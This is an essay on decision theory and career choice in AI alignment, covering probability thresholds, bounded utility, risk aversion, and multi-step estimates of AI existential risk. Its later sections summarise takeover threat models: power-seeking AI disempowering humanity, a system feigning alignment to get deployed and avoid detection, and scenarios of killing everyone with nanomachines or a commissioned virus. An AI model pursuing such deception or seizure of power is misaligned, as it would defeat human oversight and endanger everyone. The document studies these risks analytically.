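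Nicholas Smith argues that we may ignore small probabilities but don't have to. Everyone agrees that we may ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero, and he thinks a rule for people with limited time and brainpower must allow some margin of error, so we may also ignore probabilities up to some small ε. Wilkinson answers that if every such rule needs a margin, this one does too. We could then ignore probabilities up to 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. Smith avoids some of this by preferring a threshold below the probability of the least likely outcome in any gamble with finitely many outcomes, but that version also allows fanaticism.

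It is also hard to say what a person should ignore. In the version Kosonen calls naive discounting, you assume that one of the outcomes above the threshold will happen, then maximise expected value as usual. But the answer depends on how finely you describe the outcomes. Suppose a programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and could do so in a million equally likely ways. Each way has a 1 in a billion chance, so with Buffon's threshold you would count the programme's success if you described it as one outcome, but ignore it if you described it as a million.

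Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair they call tail discounting. You rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extremes at each end, except to break ties. Redescribing the outcomes then makes no difference. But with a threshold of 1 in 10,000, saving one person with a probability just above the threshold would be at least as good as saving everyone on Earth with a probability just below it.

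### Small probabilities and small differences

These rules affect the case for alignment work less than they first appear to. In the earlier example, the baseline risk of catastrophe is 5%. One extra worker lowers it by 1 in 600,000, which raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 95% to about 95.00017%. The change is tiny, but survival and catastrophe both remain likely enough that a person who ignores outcomes with tiny probabilities has no reason to ignore either. She therefore counts the worker's whole effect.

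Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that in nearly every practical case, an action slightly changes the probability of an outcome that might happen anyway. A voter, for example, slightly raises the chance of a candidate who might win without her vote. Pascal's mugging is different because the promised reward has almost no chance of arriving unless you pay.

People who dislike fanaticism will probably want to resist both kinds of long shot. Tarsney shows that they can't always do so without giving up something very plausible. They have to accept circular preferences, reject a minimal dominance principle, or hold that some outcome is so good or so bad that nothing could be better or worse. He concludes that rationality may neither require nor forbid chasing tiny improvements in the odds. In his view, a person can reasonably have no settled preference between a sure good and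 a very small increase in the chance of an enormous one.

That would make career choice largely a matter of judgement. People who work on alignment and people who work on malaria could not justifiably call each other irrational.

### Putting a ceiling on value

A person can also avoid fanaticism by holding that there is a limit to how much any outcome counts. Economists call this a bounded utility function. Suppose that the utility of saving n lives is:

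n / (n + 10 billion)

Saving 10 billion lives has a utility of one half, and saving any number of lives has a utility below 1. A chance p of saving any number of lives is therefore worth less than p. Saving a million people for certain has a utility of about 1 in 10,000, so someone with this function would never give that up for a smaller chance of saving more people, however many more. For 1,000 people saved for certain, the limit is about 1 in 10 million. Unlike Buffon's threshold, the smallest chance worth taking depends on what you would give up for it.

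With this function, a 1 in 600,000 chance of saving 8.2 billion people is as good as saving about 7,500 for certain, compared with 13,700 on ordinary expected value. The same money spent on malaria nets saves about 1,450, so alignment is still about five times as good. But if the 10 billion in the formula were 1 billion, the two would be almost equally good. Future generations also add much less, because saving 10^14 future lives has about twice the utility of saving everyone alive today, compared with 12,000 times on ordinary expected value.

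A ceiling has some strange results. Beckstead and Thomas describe two coin tosses. The first gives you 10^10 years of happy life if it lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. The second gives you 10^80 years of happy life for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. If 10^10 years already takes you close enough to the ceiling, you should choose the first toss, giving up an even chance of about 10^80 extra years to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery.

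Wilkinson adds that multiplying all the stakes by the same number can reverse your preference. With the function above, a 1 in 100 chance of saving a million people is better than saving 1,000 for certain. If both groups are a million times larger, the sure option is better. Wilkinson considers this a defect, since each life is worth the same however many others there are. Many people would call it sensible caution with large stakes, and it is probably the easiest of these results to accept.

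A more serious problem arises if the ceiling applies to the total value of the universe. Suppose a trillion good lives were already lived in distant galaxies. By the formula, saving a million people on Earth would matter only about a ten-thousandth as much as it would otherwise. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that greatly improving the lives of the world's poorest people could be almost worthless because things went well far away and long ago. Someone could apply the ceiling only to the difference her own actions make, but that has problems too, discussed in the next section.

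### When the evidence is too coarse

All these rules assume that we know what the probabilities are. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that often we don't, and that this can be a reason to treat a small one as zero. (Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that, among other things, builds tools to help donors compare causes.)

The chance that a fair coin first lands heads on the hundredth toss is 1 in 2^100. We can calculate this tiny probability exactly because we know how coins work. Nobody has a comparable model of how often muggers who claim magical powers tell the truth. Our evidence may be good enough to separate a chance of 1 in 10 from 1 in 100, but not 1 in 10 million from 1 in 10 billion or from zero. According to Rethink Priorities, we are sometimes justified in rounding the probability down to zero in such cases.

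This approach avoids the common complaint that any particular threshold is arbitrary. It puts the cut-off where the evidence runs out, which can be lower for asteroids than for muggers. It also explains why someone may ignore a mugger but should still compare two asteroid defences. If one missile launcher has a known 1 in 1 billion chance of success and another has half that, anyone should prefer the first at the same price, but a person who had rounded both chances down to zero would have no reason to.

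Epistemic rounding down is a real difficulty for alignment. The programme's 1 in 1,000 and the worker's 1 in 600,000 are both based on guesses. A sceptic who thinks the evidence can't show whether alignment research reduces the risk at all could round both figures down, however large they were.

Weak evidence doesn't always justify estimating the effect of the work as zero. If the evidence fits any effect between nothing and a 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk, zero is the most pessimistic estimate in the range, and any reasonable average is higher. Zero makes more sense if the work is as likely to raise the risk by 1 in 100,000 as to lower it by that amount. That could be true of some projects, but it is harder to believe about the field as a whole.

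### Dividing a programme into small acts

The worst problem for a fixed threshold is that people can divide almost any worthwhile effort into actions whose individual probabilities of making a difference fall below it. In an example Rethink Priorities takes from Richard Chappell, an asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth, and people could take a billion actions, each of which would independently lower the risk by 1 in a billion at a moderate cost. If everyone ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million, nobody acts, and the asteroid kills everyone.

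If each missile has an independent 1 in a billion chance of stopping the asteroid, a billion missiles have about a 63% chance of stopping it. On average, each missile saves about five of the 8.2 billion people alive. But if everyone follows the rule of ignoring such small probabilities, nobody fires, and they collectively give up that 63% chance of survival.

Alignment work can be divided in the same way. A programme of 600 workers that lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000 passes Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, but each worker's share of that reduction, 1 in 600,000, fails both. One year of a forty-year career lowers the risk by about 1 in 24 million, and a week by about 1 in a billion. A worker with a threshold of 1 in a million would consider the career worthwhile but ignore the effect of each year of it.

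The same thing happens with ordinary precautions. Suppose the 1% lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is spread over 50,000 trips. The chance on each trip is then 1 in 5 million, and a driver who applied Buffon's threshold to each trip separately would never wear a seatbelt. Adding up the trips makes the seatbelt worthwhile, but then we need to know whether to add up one year's trips, a lifetime's, or everyone's.

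Kosonen considers this problem as part of a larger question, which is whether people who ignore small probabilities should reject longtermism. She examines three reasons why they might:

1. An existential catastrophe may be too unlikely to count.
2. The future may be too small once we ignore speculative possibilities such as space settlement and digital minds.
3. One person may be too unlikely to make the difference.

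She concludes that none of them defeats longtermism. In the alignment example, the 5% risk is far above every proposed threshold. In a comparison in the previous section, AI safety matched malaria nets with only about 25 billion future people, so the future doesn't have to be vast either.

The remaining reason is the hardest to answer, because a single person's chance of deciding whether a catastrophe happens is tiny. Kosonen observes that people acting together might well make a difference even when one person would not. She describes cases like the asteroid as each-we dilemmas, in which each person follows the rule and the group does badly as a result. She discusses a way to avoid them, which she calls collective difference-making, in which people apply the threshold to the group's chance of making a difference. The 600 workers would then ask whether a chance of 1 in 1,000 is large enough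 to count, and if it is, each would count her own share of it.

This seems better than applying the threshold to each person, because whether a disaster is worth preventing should not depend on how many people share the work. It also doesn't justify paying the mugger. A billion people firing independent missiles have a much better chance of success than one person, but a billion people paying the same mugger still rely on one story, which is no more likely to be true. Alignment lies between these cases. Research projects can fail for different reasons, but if the whole approach is mistaken, they will all fail and adding workers won't help.

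The collective version still needs a way to choose the group. A researcher could count her own team, everyone now working on alignment, or everyone who ever will. With a large enough group, almost any cause passes the threshold.

### Which rules exclude alignment work

The table applies each rule to three reductions in risk. A reduction of 1 in 1,000 is the effect of the whole programme in the example, 1 in a million is slightly less than the effect of one career, and 1 in a billion is about the effect of one worker's week. The entries for Buffon, Condorcet and Monton are based on the assumption that people compare their threshold with the reduction in risk rather than with the probability of the catastrophe. "Counts" means only that a person following the rule takes the effect into account. Another use of the money may still be better.

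| Rule | Threshold | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value with no ceiling | None | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Discounting, Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| Discounting, Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| Discounting, Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Tail discounting | Applies to extreme outcomes, not to the difference made | Counts if the catastrophe is likelier than the threshold | Same | Same |
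| Bounded utility (the function above) | None fixed | As good as 4.5 million lives for certain | As good as 4,500 lives | As good as 4 or 5 lives |
| Stochastic dominance | None fixed | Counts | Counts | Counts, if we are uncertain enough about the rest of the universe |
| Epistemic rounding down | Where the evidence runs out | Depends on the evidence | Depends on the evidence | Depends on the evidence |

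Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds exclude a career in alignment if each worker considers only her own effect, but they don't exclude the programme as a whole. A government could therefore fund the programme while every graduate who used the same rule declined to join. If the workers apply the threshold to their combined effect, neither rule excludes their careers. Monton's threshold excludes nothing in the table. Tail discounting would exclude alignment only for someone who thinks the catastrophe itself is less likely than the threshold, which is 1 in 10,000 with Buffon's figure.

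Epistemic rounding down could exclude the career, the programme or both, depending on how strong the evidence is that alignment research works. A ceiling on value excludes neither, but it removes most of the value that future generations add and could make malaria nets the better choice if the comparison is close.

A sceptic who rules out alignment careers because the probability of success is too low therefore has to defend a probability threshold above 1 in 600,000 and apply it to each person separately. That threshold would also rule out voting to influence the result of an election with 10 million voters.

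## Aversion to risk and the wish to make a difference

Most people depart from expected value even when the probabilities aren't tiny. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. She can visit one nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 in expectation, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

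She chooses as she does because she cares more about how badly the day could go than about how well. A ceiling on value can't explain her choice, because the hundredth bird pleases her as much as the first. If she has the same attitude to catastrophes, alignment work could look better or worse to her than it would if she went by expected value alone, depending on whether she is afraid that the world will go badly or that her own efforts will achieve nothing.

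### Giving more weight to the worse outcome

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, describes a theory that allows for choices like Sheila's, risk-weighted expected utility. Suppose an option has two possible outcomes, and p is the probability of the better one. Its value is:

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

The function r represents the person's attitude to risk. It converts each probability into a weight, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and the weight never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. For a risk-averse person, r curves upwards, as in r(p) = p². An even chance of 100 birds is then worth only 25, so Sheila takes the 49 birds.

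Suppose the better outcome is humanity's survival and the worse one is a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, survival has a weight of 0.9², or 0.81. If alignment research lowers the risk to 9%, the weight rises to 0.91², or 0.8281. The weight increases by 0.0181, compared with 0.01 under expected value, so the risk-averse person values the research 81% more.

A risk-averse person would value a small reduction in risk less if she thought catastrophe was very likely. Cutting the risk from 90% to 89% raises the weight on survival by only 0.0021, about a fifth of the increase under expected value. This is because survival is unlikely at that level of risk, and risk-averse people give little weight to unlikely good outcomes.

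Buchak makes a similar distinction between existential insurance, which lowers the chance of something terrible such as nuclear war, and an existential lottery ticket, which raises the chance of something wonderful such as settling other galaxies. She compares both with a health programme that reliably does a little good. In her example, each of the three adds one unit of expected value. A risk-averse donor ranks the insurance first and the lottery ticket last, a donor who likes risk does the reverse, and both rank the health programme second.

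A donor who is averse to ambiguity, meaning that she prefers gambles whose probabilities are well established, might choose the health programme over the insurance. Suppose the insurance could add anything from zero to two units, because nobody knows how well it works. If she gives the most pessimistic estimate three quarters of the weight and the most optimistic one quarter, she values the insurance at half a unit. She then prefers the health programme, which adds one unit, unless she is also risk-averse enough to favour the insurance anyway.

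But Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the desire to make a difference* that the size of the risk is ambiguous too, and they see no particular reason to think that working on it adds to the ambiguity. If the risk of catastrophe is somewhere between 1% and 20%, and a programme removes a tenth of it, whatever its true size, the range narrows to between 0.9% and 18%. A donor who plans for the worst case would credit the programme with reducing the risk by two percentage points. She would credit it with less if the share it removes were just as uncertain.

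### Aversion to making no difference

Suppose Sheila can fund a project with a 1% chance of averting a catastrophe, and she dreads wasting her money. For her, the better outcome is that the project averts the catastrophe, and the worse one is that it changes nothing. If she weights the probability of the better outcome by r(p) = p², the 1% chance gets a weight of 0.0001, a hundredth of its weight under expected value. Greaves and colleagues call this attitude difference-making risk aversion.

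The table applies both kinds of aversion to the earlier example, in which the baseline risk is 5% and 600 alignment workers lower it by 1 in 1,000. It shows how many lives someone would have to save for certain to do as much good, counting only people alive today and using r(p) = p² for both kinds.

| Attitude | One worker | All 600 together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 13,700 | 8.2 million |
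| Averse to the world going badly | 26,000 | 15.6 million |
| Averse to making no difference | 0.02 | 8,200 |
| Lives saved by malaria nets for the same money | 1,450 | 870,000 |

A worker who is averse to the world going badly finds alignment about 18 times as good as nets, but if she is averse to making no difference, she finds nets more than 60,000 times as good as alignment. If the whole team shared that second aversion and applied it to their combined effect, they would still do better to buy nets.

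Greaves and colleagues say that many people who want to do the most good fund health programmes instead of work to prevent extinction, and give risk aversion as their reason. This reason works only if they mean the risk that their own contribution will make little difference. Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude conflicts with benevolence, which they define as wanting the world to be better. In one of their examples, Jon can help rescue people after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and 14 others will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. If Jon always prefers to make a bigger difference, he should hope for the severe landslide.

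Jon can't choose how bad the landslide is, so his preference is harmless. But people who are averse to making no difference can also make choices that are worse for the world. In a version of another example from Greaves and colleagues, the value of the world depends on a coin toss and on what you do:

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 30 |

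Option A gives the world an even chance of ending up at 10 or 20, and option B gives it an even chance of ending up at 10 or 30. B is clearly better, and in the terms of the previous section it stochastically dominates A. But A improves the world by 10 in either case, while B improves it by 30 or not at all. With r(p) = p², an even chance of adding 30 is worth only 7.5, so a person who is averse to making no difference chooses A.

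Groups of such people can do even worse. Suppose Rio and Renzo each choose between two projects. The safe one saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing half a life. The risky one saves four lives or none, with equal chances. Their risky projects depend on opposite assumptions, so if both men choose the risky one, exactly one of them will succeed. With r(p) = p², each man values an even chance of saving four lives at one life, so he prefers the safe project, which is worth one and a half. Together they achieve the equivalent of saving three lives, when they could have saved four for certain.

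The loss can be much larger in research, where many teams may have to fail for one to succeed. Suppose an epidemic will kill a million people unless someone finds a cure, and exactly one of 100 approaches will work. If 100 laboratories try one each, they are certain to find it. But each laboratory has only a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding, which it would value at just 100 lives if it had the same attitude to risk. If each could save 120 people by doing routine medical work instead, they would all do that, saving 12,000 people and letting a million die. Alignment researchers can't be sure that any of their approaches will work, but they would also lose a great deal if everyone avoided the ones that will probably fail.

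People who care only about the world can also end up with a bad result, for instance because they are mistaken about what others will do. Greaves and colleagues reply that the mistake causes the bad result in those cases, whereas Rio and Renzo have made no mistake and get a bad result only because of their preferences. Greaves and colleagues admit that the argument isn't conclusive. Two people with different degrees of aversion to the world going badly can also get a worse result than they could have had. Rio and Renzo would choose well if they were averse to risk in the difference they make together, though this again leaves the problem of how to choose the group.

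Another defence is that people want their lives to have mattered. Someone who spends forty years on alignment and changes nothing may feel that she gave up a lot for no reason. Greaves and colleagues don't claim that this wish is immoral, but they doubt that benevolence can give meaning to a person's life if she acts against it. That seems right for a foundation, whose purpose is to help other people. It is less decisive for a graduate choosing a career, who may also reasonably care how her own life goes. She can choose global health because she wants to see results, but her preference is not evidence that alignment work does less good.

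### If the future might be terrible

In the first calculation, a risk-averse person values alignment work more because catastrophe is the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew considers a worse possibility, in which humanity survives for a billion years and nearly everyone suffers, perhaps as slaves of a small ruling class. He argues that a risk-averse donor who judges the future by its total happiness should then prefer extinction.

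Pettigrew imagines two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end for humanity, raises it by the same amount. He measures value in years of extremely happy life and uses r(p) = p^1.5, which represents less aversion to risk than p². With that function, Sheila would consider an even chance of 100 birds about as good as 35 for certain.

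With more than two outcomes, you start from the value of the worst one and add each improvement in turn, multiplied by r applied to the probability of doing at least that well. The best outcome therefore gets a weight of r(p), where p is its probability, and the worst gets 1 − r(q), where q is the probability of avoiding it. The table shows Pettigrew's values and probabilities and the resulting weights.

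| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

In the expected value calculation, the long happy future counts 100 times as much as the miserable one, and a donation to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion years of extremely happy life. With the risk-averse weights, the miserable future counts nearly five times as much as the happy one. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely in the same proportion, so a risk-averse donor does better by giving to the Quiet End Foundation.

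Pettigrew also argues that donors who are not risk-averse should choose the same way. He imagines the leader of eight climbers roped together, who must decide for them all whether to attempt a dangerous slope. Five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because people who choose for others and might harm them should give extra weight to the most cautious. Buchak's stricter principle is to assume that others have the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless we know otherwise. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, she argues that climate policy should give more weight to the worse outcomes. Since most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, Pettigrew concludes that we should be cautious on their behalf.

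He doesn't want anyone to redirect their donations, and says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw. He expects many readers to take the argument as a reason to reject the longtermist's values instead.

Pettigrew's result holds for any probability of extinction, but it is sensitive to the odds of the two extreme futures, which are guesses. If the probability of the miserable future is 1 in 25 million instead of 1 in 10 million, the same donor prefers the Happy Future Fund. She also prefers it if both extreme futures are 100 times as likely as he assumes, even though the happy one is still 100 times as likely as the miserable one. A donor with r(p) = p² would still choose extinction in both cases, so the conclusion also depends on how averse to risk the donor is.

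Pettigrew considers whether art, science and other achievements might make the happy future better than its total pleasure alone would make it. With his original risk function, they would have to make it between two and three times as good to change the result. With r(p) = p^1.6, even eight times as good would not be enough. The Happy Future Fund could also spend some of its money on improving the future if humanity survives. That quickly reverses the result for his original donor, but not for one who is considerably more risk-averse.

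In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2022), Mogensen raises a different objection to the argument about choosing for others. He argues that we know of no acceptable way to combine people's interests that both respects their attitudes to risk and works when our choices affect who will exist. In his reply, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew describes this as a tension between Buchak's reasons for her principle and total utilitarianism.

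One of Pettigrew's own examples shows that respecting people's attitudes to risk can conflict with maximising total wellbeing. Ann is neutral about risk and Bob is averse to it. Under the first plan, Ann gains 12 units of wellbeing if a coin lands heads and loses 8 if it lands tails, while Bob gets nothing. Under the second, Bob takes that gamble and Ann gets one unit for certain. Both prefer the first plan, but the second has a higher total however the coin lands, so a total utilitarian chooses it. Pettigrew replies that a total utilitarian would make this choice on any plausible decision rule, including expected value. He is right, but this is awkward for someone who is cautious out of respect for the people affected.

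The argument applies only weakly to AI. An AI takeover might not be a quiet end, because the conscious AI workers mentioned earlier might suffer, so someone who most fears a long miserable future has a reason to work on preventing such a takeover. Someone who counts only people alive today can mostly ignore the billion years of misery, because future people would live through nearly all of it.

### Risk aversion in a comparison of causes

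Laura Duffy tested how much these attitudes matter for donors in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (October 2023). She modelled two hypothetical projects for reducing existential and other catastrophic risks, one risky and one conservative. The risky project does more good in expectation than the conservative one, but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. For each, she considered benefits lasting 100 to 1,000 years and 10,000 to 100,000 years. She compared the projects with malaria nets, campaigns to free hens from cages, and other work on health and animal welfare.

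The table shows some of her results as powers of ten. A score of 3 means $1,000 does at least 1,000 units of good, and a negative score means the donation is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Project | No risk aversion | Averse to making no difference | Averse to the worst outcomes | Averse to the worst outcomes and to ambiguity |
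|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, longer benefits | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative, longer benefits | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky, shorter benefits | 3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Conservative, shorter benefits | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Donors who are averse only to the worst outcomes still do best by funding existential-risk projects, if the benefits last long enough. Donors who are averse to making no difference should avoid all four of these projects, even if their aversion isn't extreme. On expected value, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is as good as saving ten for certain. According to Duffy's model, a donor who would need at least a 3% chance to prefer that gamble to saving ten for certain should not fund any of the four. A donor who weights probabilities by r(p) = p² would need a 10% chance.

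The scores fall below zero because the projects might cause a catastrophe. With r(p) = p², a 1 in a million chance of preventing one counts as only 1 in a trillion, but an equal chance of causing one counts as about 2 in a million. A small chance of backfiring can then outweigh a much larger chance of success.

The scores in the second column also depend on what the donor counts as making a difference. In that column, a project makes a difference only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Duffy also modelled donors who count lowering the probability of catastrophe as making a difference, but who are averse to ambiguity about how much a project lowers it. For these donors, the conservative project with longer benefits keeps its score of 4 at both levels of aversion she reports, while the risky one falls to 3 and then to −5.

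Aversion to having no impact affects other causes as well. Lobbying for a road-safety law with a 24% chance of passing does about as much good in expectation as malaria nets, but even low to moderate aversion at least halves the value of the lobbying relative to nets. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* describes how one kind of risk aversion makes helping insects, which may not be conscious, more attractive, while two others make it less so.

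Duffy warns that many of her inputs are guesses. Her high scores for hens, for example, depend on how much she thinks they can suffer. She assumes they are about 90% likely to be conscious and, if so, have an average capacity for welfare 0.29 times that of humans. If that capacity is only 0.01 to 0.04 times that of humans, the campaigns probably still do more good than nets, but less than ten times as much. She also leaves out the possibility of vast suffering in the future, so her results don't test Pettigrew's argument. Neither existential-risk project is specifically about alignment.

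Rethink Priorities now plans to calculate expected value alongside several risk-averse rules, partly to find options that do well on all of them. None of the existential-risk projects in the table does, but the conservative ones come close, since they score negatively only for donors who insist on averting an actual catastrophe.

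## Arguments for AI risk with many steps

The examples so far assume a 5% baseline risk. The best-known step-by-step estimate of the risk from AI multiplies six probabilities together and reaches a similar figure. Critics object that a conclusion that depends on so many uncertain steps deserves little confidence.

A conjunctive argument needs all of its steps to be true for its conclusion to follow. If each step has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 64% for two steps, 26% for six and 11% for ten. A reader who agrees with each of ten steps may end up believing a conclusion that is probably false.

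The critics are right that a series of likely steps can lead to an unlikely conclusion. But multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the right answer only if those probabilities are correct, and people often use incorrect ones.

### Conditional probabilities

The probability for each step has to be conditional on the steps before it, which means that you suppose they have all happened and then ask how likely the next one is. For three steps, the rule is:

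P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and a catastrophe happens only if six things all go wrong. If alignment is hard, each has a 90% chance of going wrong. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Before we know which is true, each has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. The correct answer is about 27%, the average of 53% (0.9 to the sixth power) and almost zero.

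Treating the failures as independent makes the catastrophe look 17 times less likely than it is. Once one thing has gone wrong, alignment is probably hard, so further failures are more likely. The chance that the second thing goes wrong is then 82%, not 50%, and if it does, the chance that the third goes wrong is 89%.

The mistake can also make a risk look too high. An early AI accident might frighten governments into regulating AI strictly, which would make a later catastrophe less likely. If you multiply the chance of the accident by the chance of a catastrophe in a world without the accident, you overestimate the chance that both happen.

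### Six premises about power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses conditional probabilities throughout. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, which makes grants for work on AI risk. The report covers AI systems that are better than the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

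| What has to be true by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
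| This power-seeking permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of alignment reflects two doubts. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any circumstances, but a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and developers can restrict those. He also wasn't sure how often a dangerous system would look attractive to deploy. It might pretend to be aligned, but it would need a reason to care about being deployed, and it would have to avoid being caught. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many other problems first.

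He gives the next premise a higher probability, 65%, because he is already supposing that developers have strong incentives to build these systems and that dangerous ones are much easier to build than safe ones. Somebody careless will then probably deploy a dangerous one. He gives the step from damage to disempowerment a lower probability because he thinks governments and companies might still get the problem under control after a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas.

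Carlsmith calls the result unstable. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that involve power-seeking but don't fit all six premises. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

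In May 2022, he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He did not say which premises he had changed his mind about, but small changes are enough to bring the estimate close to 10%. Raising the five lower probabilities by five or ten points each, to 75%, 90%, 45%, 75% and 45%, gives 9.7%. He has since written that high-level arguments for AI risk, including his own report, rarely contain much detail about how an AI system is motivated or what it would consider before trying to seize power. He tried to give more of that detail in a later report on scheming, in which AI systems pretend to be aligned to gain power later.

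The percentages in the table are therefore a record of what one careful person thought in 2021. Someone who now takes it for granted that developers can build APS systems and want to, and who keeps the other four figures, gets 9.9%. But the other figures should probably change too. In 2021, Carlsmith noted that 50 years was a long time for research on alignment to make progress, and if such systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had much less time. (The next section covers the recent evidence.)

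### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks calculations like this often come out too low, and he calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman quotes his explanation and replies to it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

According to Yudkowsky, even forecasters who know they need conditional probabilities find them hard to estimate, because imagining a surprising event changes our beliefs less than seeing it happen. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination in 2016. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver judged the later stages by his original opinion of Trump, even though a Trump who had won the early contests would have been a much stronger candidate than Silver first thought.

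People also forget that the conclusion may be reachable without one of the stages. And they tend to avoid extreme probabilities, which causes a larger error as the number of stages grows. If a claim has ten stages, each with a 99% chance of holding, the whole claim has about a 90% chance of being true. A forecaster who thinks 99% sounds overconfident and writes 90% for each stage will get about 35%. A sceptic who wants a lower number can get one by adding more stages.

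Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman answers that he did use conditional probabilities and that he knows of no other realistic route to revival. He had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if his estimate had been high enough. He admits that his first version, which he later corrected, had so many categories for unspecified problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

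He still recommends dividing a forecast into steps, because people have little basis for answering a large question in one guess. Businesses predict how many people will become customers this way, and he says it works much better than guessing the total. But a business can count how many people complete each step and correct its estimates. Nobody has counts like that for an AI catastrophe, so a forecaster who is too timid at every step may never find out.

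Carlsmith knew about these problems and tried to check for them by rewriting his argument with three premises. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He also restated both versions as reasons to expect that humanity would be fine, and got a 95% chance of safety each time. He doesn't think the agreement proves much, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He defends the method by pointing out that some events do require many things to happen, and that this can be easy to miss in a short argument. Bias in one way of estimating also doesn't show that another way is better.

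In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, put his own numbers into the three-premise version. He got 77% and thought this was probably too low, partly because he had made the estimates quickly and not fully allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | How many times higher |
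|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Dangerous ones are much easier to build and still look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| They disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 5% | 77% | 17 |

Both men use the same three steps, so the number of steps can't explain why one of them gets a result 17 times as high as the other. A dislike of extreme probabilities can't explain much of the gap either. Someone who believed the probability was 95% but was reluctant to say so might write 80%, but would be very unlikely to write 20%.

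Soares and Carlsmith disagree mostly about whether people could stop a dangerous system once it was in use. Soares thinks a system capable of deep enough thought could design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's blood and then kill everyone at once. In his replies, Carlsmith doubts that such abilities would appear suddenly. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, he says, and it took time before one could cross the Atlantic. He also finds it harder to describe how an AI system would take over without advanced biotechnology, nanotechnology or an almost unlimited ability to hack computers. Soares thinks a system could have these abilities and that they would easily be enough.

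The multiple-stage fallacy is a good reason for Carlsmith to check whether his probabilities are too low, but replacing them with Soares's would require evidence about how suddenly AI systems will become dangerous and how well people could respond.

### Detailed stories

Long arguments can also be too persuasive. One prediction might be that an AI system will kill everyone within 50 years, and another that it will do so by copying itself to rented computers and paying a laboratory to make a virus. The second must be less likely, because the first would also come true if the AI system killed everyone in some other way. But the second may seem more likely, because it explains how the disaster would happen. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

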